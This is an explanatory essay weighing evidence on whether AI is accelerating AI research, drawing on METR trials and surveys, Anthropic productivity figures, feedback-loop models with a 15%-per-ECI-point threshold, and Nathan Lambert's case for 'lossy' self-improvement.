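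Under his central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, AI that did half of all research tasks instantly and at no cost would speed up research at most about sixfold, and AI that did 90% of them at most about 370-fold. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the limits would be twofold and tenfold. So for progress to keep accelerating, AI has to become more efficient and also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

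Tadepalli estimates the speed of that takeover from METR's time horizons. Under his assumptions about how long research tasks take, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting return is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), and a value above 1 is enough for acceleration. Efficiency, with a return of 1.07, is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

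The return of 3.45 is probably too optimistic. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, but METR found that models which did well on long programming tasks could not design a useful AI evaluation. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% does not reflect the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

AI may also speed up some parts of training and not others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one part 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half. Efficiency would rise quickly for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other part too. An estimate of r made during the quick rise would look much higher than the long-run value.

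### Feedback through chips and revenue

Fixing the number of chips isolates the effect of better software, but more capable AI also earns money that can buy chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general model of networks in which progress in one part of the economy helps the others. Cunningham and colleagues explain that these feedback loops add together, so progress can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough to accelerate it alone.

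Cunningham and colleagues adapt this to AI by adding up the strengths of the feedback loops. If the sum is one, the ECI rises in a straight line, and if it is above one, the ECI accelerates. The software loop contributes r multiplied by the rise in research productivity per ECI point and by 6.5. With an r of 1 and a rise of 9%, it contributes about 0.6, so progress on the ECI would slow if everything else stayed fixed.

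In a second loop, better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips and larger training runs. Each year, revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold and the ECI has risen by 14 points, so revenue has grown roughly 8% per point. If better AI caused all of that growth, and companies bought chips in proportion to their revenue, this loop would add about 0.5, bringing the total to about 1.1, just enough for acceleration. Additional chips for experiments and AI agents would raise the total further.

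This calculation overstates the effect, because some revenue growth comes from marketing and wider adoption, and companies have bought many of their chips with investors' money. Still, it shows that a software feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can contribute to accelerating growth overall, and that forecasts that assume a fixed supply of chips may understate growth over several years.

Better chips would strengthen the feedback loop. Forethought reports that r has historically been about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the chips used in AI, though both figures may be too high. Hardware research therefore seems to face much milder diminishing returns than software research, but the hardware feedback loop is slower.

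Growth in computing capacity for AI also depends on people being willing and able to pay for it. Capacity has been growing far faster than any economy, and cannot do so indefinitely unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Local opposition can also slow this growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that it contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

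## How much today's AI speeds up the making of the next AI

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much more research gets done each time AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues express this as the rise in research productivity per ECI point, and say they have "almost no evidence" about it. The little evidence available comes from trials, surveys, company records, tests of AI agents working alone, and the recent pace of progress at Anthropic.

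### Trials with experienced programmers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, as METR (2026) notes in its report on a follow-up trial. The developers believed AI had sped them up, and on average they overestimated how much it helped by about 40 percentage points.

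That result applies to AI tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI might have made no difference to either group.

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would forbid it for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. Developers'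 time had also become harder to record, because they often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would cover only part of AI research, because it would measure how quickly programmers finish assigned tasks but not whether they choose better experiments. It would also compare AI with no AI, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much more a new model helps than the previous one did. Cunningham and colleagues list a trial comparing new models with previous ones among the data they would most like to have.

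### What researchers report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and companies can run them on their own research staff. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard many times faster with AI but gain little value if the dashboard was never important to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

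Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5-fold in March 2027. March 2025 falls within METR's original trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the survey. METR found other reasons for doubt. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could look at had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

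The best-known figure from inside an AI company is higher. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity in a poll of 130 people on the company's internal chat. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys imagine doing all their current work without AI, including tasks they would never have taken on without it, which would inflate their answers. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a similar staff survey because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

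By November the claimed gains had grown again. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold gain from models the company uses internally. If people exaggerate by a constant factor, the trend in these reports is more trustworthy than their level. But the rise from twofold to fourfold to 12-fold is not a measured trend, because Anthropic's staff and METR's respondents answered different questions.

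### More code and more work led by Claude

Company records cover real research rather than test tasks, but they mostly count activity. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

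If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. It could be smaller if much of the work Claude leads is work nobody would have bothered to do before.

The figures for code are larger. In October 2026, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported that each Anthropic engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about eight times for the second quarter. If both figures measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nothing else suggests that research sped up nearly as much.

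Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from the eightfold rise how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, though some colleagues disagreed with the modelling. One comment on Kwa's post describes a limit. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. By the same reasoning, a 45-fold rise would require other work to have taken only about 2% of the time. It is much more likely that engineers now produce a lot of code that wasn't worth writing by hand.

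The same thing has happened elsewhere in the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases had risen by only 30% and downloads had not kept up, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* In AI research, code is mostly a way to run experiments, so more of it speeds up progress only if researchers also have enough good ideas and enough chips to test them.

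### How far agents get on their own

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure of AI's research ability that counts wages, the cost of running the AI and the cost of computing power for experiments. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the total budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the humans on a larger one.

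METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best entries take less than two minutes, but some of the methods are now used well beyond the contest. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% cut in training time takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then had the agents try to beat a record from March 2026.

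GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress on the NanoGPT contest, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,000. Human work costing $3,000 produces an improvement of just over 1%. The Decoder compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort on the contest. METR concluded that agents working alone had not dramatically changed progress on NanoGPT.

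The "apple-picking" model, by Cunningham and a METR colleague, may explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even when the agent can beat a human on a budget of $1,000. In the model, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, like a fruit picker who reaches only the lower branches. The first run takes most of the fruit within reach, so the second finds little, while a person with a ladder can keep picking. Agents should therefore do better than humans on small budgets and worse on large ones, which is what two earlier sets of research tests found.

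The model implies diminishing returns to running the same agent repeatedly, but not to building better agents. A more capable agent can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't. Whether each new agent finds fewer improvements than the last, as many or more depends on how many exist at each level of difficulty, and the NanoGPT results cover too few models to settle this. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually stop diminishing faster than humans' do. The two cost curves would then never cross, and the measure would stop making sense, as a time horizon does when it becomes infinite.

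METR did not test Claude Fable 5 or other models newer than Opus 4.8, and The Decoder expects these newer models to do better. METR also did not test people working with agents, which is how AI companies do most of their research. A combined team could achieve more than either alone, though METR's 2025 trial showed that it can also achieve less.

Unlike NanoGPT, much of AI research has no single score to improve. Evidence about models' research judgment is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But models have failed at designing AI evaluations, which suggests that good judgment in one part of research may not carry over to another.

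### The doubling at Anthropic

Another approach is to look at the results and ask whether AI is improving faster than it used to. For the most detailed attempt so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

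The public evidence is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

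METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

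If AI did double the pace, it must have multiplied researchers' productivity by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes through the arithmetic:

1. Capability comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't changed, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
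3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary gain in labour is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report. This is weak confirmation, because the estimate could easily have been fivefold or twentyfold, and people tend to exaggerate their own gains. The third step matters more to whether growth is linear. If each further improvement is harder, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

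Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the second step. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling progress therefore takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

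METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because experiments use a separate supply of computing power. AI arguably still deserves the credit if its usefulness persuaded Anthropic to run more experiments. But the distinction matters for predicting what happens next, because a speed-up that needs ever more chips would fade if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. Davidson thinks it shows that recent gains in capability added a great deal of research labour, and that a shortage of experiments did not prevent the pace from doubling. Experiments could still become a bottleneck later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic ran many more experiments, the doubling is also weaker evidence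 of how much labour can achieve without more of them.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues published their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026, before METR's assessment. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

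The threshold comes from the cost of an ECI point. Gaining a point through better algorithms means raising algorithmic efficiency by a factor of e^(1/6.5). If the return to research, r, is 1, the next point then needs research effort to be higher by the same factor to arrive as quickly. Let g be the natural logarithm of the factor by which each point raises research effort. With outside inputs fixed and λ equal to 1, the pace is:

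ECI points per year = constant × e^((g − 1/6.5) × ECI)

At the threshold, g is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so the exponent is zero. Progress on the ECI is then exactly linear, because each gain in productivity matches the rise in difficulty.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the fourfold gain from the Mythos Preview survey by the time of Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

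At 9%, the pace would halve about every 10 points if the numbers of people and chips stopped increasing. The table starts from 7 points a year, roughly what better algorithms have been adding. Its last column shows what would happen if the numbers of people and chips instead kept growing at their old exponential rates.

| Rise in research productivity per ECI point | Pace after 10 more points, inputs fixed | Years to gain 10 points, inputs fixed | Years to gain 30 points, inputs fixed | Long-run pace with growing inputs, compared with no help from AI |
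|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% of the original | 3.4 | 93 | The same |
| 4% | 33% | 2.6 | 34 | 1.4 times |
| 9% | 51% | 2.0 | 14 | 2.3 times |
| 15% (threshold) | Unchanged | 1.4 | 4.3 | Keeps rising |
| 20% | 133% | 1.2 | 2.9 | Keeps rising |

The halving distance depends on λ. If λ is 0.4, the pace at 9% halves about every 26 points instead of every 10, but the threshold doesn't change.

The last column helps interpret METR's result. If growth in staff and chips alone would give a steady number of points a year, and AI then starts adding 9% to research productivity with every point, the pace rises at first because researchers get more done. But faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster. Eventually this offsets the productivity gains, and the pace settles at about 2.3 times the old one. A doubling at Anthropic could therefore be the start of an explosion or a shift to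 faster but still linear progress. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Linear progress does not require an exact balance between difficulty and research power. Any gain below the threshold produces a straight line on the ECI in the long run, as long as outside inputs grow exponentially and the gain per point stays constant.

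### Whether 9% is too high or too low

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make 9% too high. The gain is also in human labour, which is only one input to research. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research output, or about 4% per point. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that their gain in value rose from 1.3-fold to twofold in a year when the ECI rose by roughly 14 points, or about 3% per point.

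On the other hand, the figure is an average, and the current value is probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point is likely increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. For example, if the first 8 of the 16 points had brought no benefit and the last 8 had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

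A cruder check uses the newer reports from Anthropic's staff, whose estimates tripled from fourfold in April 2026 to 12-fold in early November. If capability rose by 7 to 14 ECI points in that time, the gain in labour was 8% to 17% per point. The top of this range is just over the threshold, but if labour accounts for only half of research, the range falls to 4% to 8%. These figures are no more reliable than the self-reports behind them, but they show that even a 12-fold gain for researchers wouldn't by itself prove that the loop can sustain acceleration.

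The threshold is also uncertain, and a 9% gain would exceed it if the fastest published estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The calculation also covers only capability as measured by benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate first on "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code that a computer can check, without accelerating on the broader abilities that matter to the economy.

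### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

In an essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that an intelligence explosion needs three things: AI has to keep building its successors, each one has to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it goes. He expects friction to undermine all three, which he calls lossy self-improvement, so he forecasts roughly linear progress.

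The first friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error at predicting text. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful, and Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that aimed to automate model design, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed his job.

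The NanoGPT results fit this fairly well, since agents found a few improvements and then ran out. So does METR's judgment that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But according to Bot Mutiny, researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle is the second friction, diminishing returns to running more agents. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents. Some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to try similar things. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design under which the part of a job that can't be split up limits how much extra workers can speed up the whole. He thinks that part is the intuition of a few top researchers,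 along with the time it takes to run experiments.

A reader asked whether this limit is permanent or just today's bottleneck. Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling only while the part of the work that can't be divided stays the same size. If AI learns to plan research and hand out tasks, that part shrinks and the ceiling rises. Another reader suggested that researchers might turn much of their work into problems whose answers are easy to check, which large numbers of agents could then work on with little difficulty. This is plausible for making existing training code faster, but much less so for deciding what kind of model to build next.

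The third friction is access to resources. Small optimisations cost less than a million dollars a day, but Lambert doubts that any company would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI models without human control. People would keep arguing about which projects should get it. He doesn't think this friction slows progress very much, but he expects it to remain however good the models become.

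Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, in an assessment made after Lambert's essay, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That counts against expecting these frictions to slow progress soon. A doubling of pace doesn't refute Lambert, who predicted a period of rapid progress and warned that the early part of an S-shaped curve feels like an exponential. But his argument now depends on frictions that have yet to appear in the measured pace.

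Lambert's forecast is also hard to test because he doesn't say which measure of progress will be linear. The ECI rose in a nearly straight line until mid-2026 while time horizons grew exponentially, so someone could already call him right by the first measure and wrong by the second. If the frictions keep AI's contribution below the threshold, progress on the ECI is linear only while companies keep multiplying their spending, as he expects them to do for now.

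One reader complained that "lossy" was the wrong word for an argument about bottlenecks, and Lambert answered that the idea needed a name to catch on. He also told readers that, by his own definition, artificial general intelligence had mostly arrived. He therefore thinks very highly of current models but is sceptical about how fast they will improve. If the pace of progress doubled again without faster growth in computing power or staff, that would be hard to reconcile with his view.
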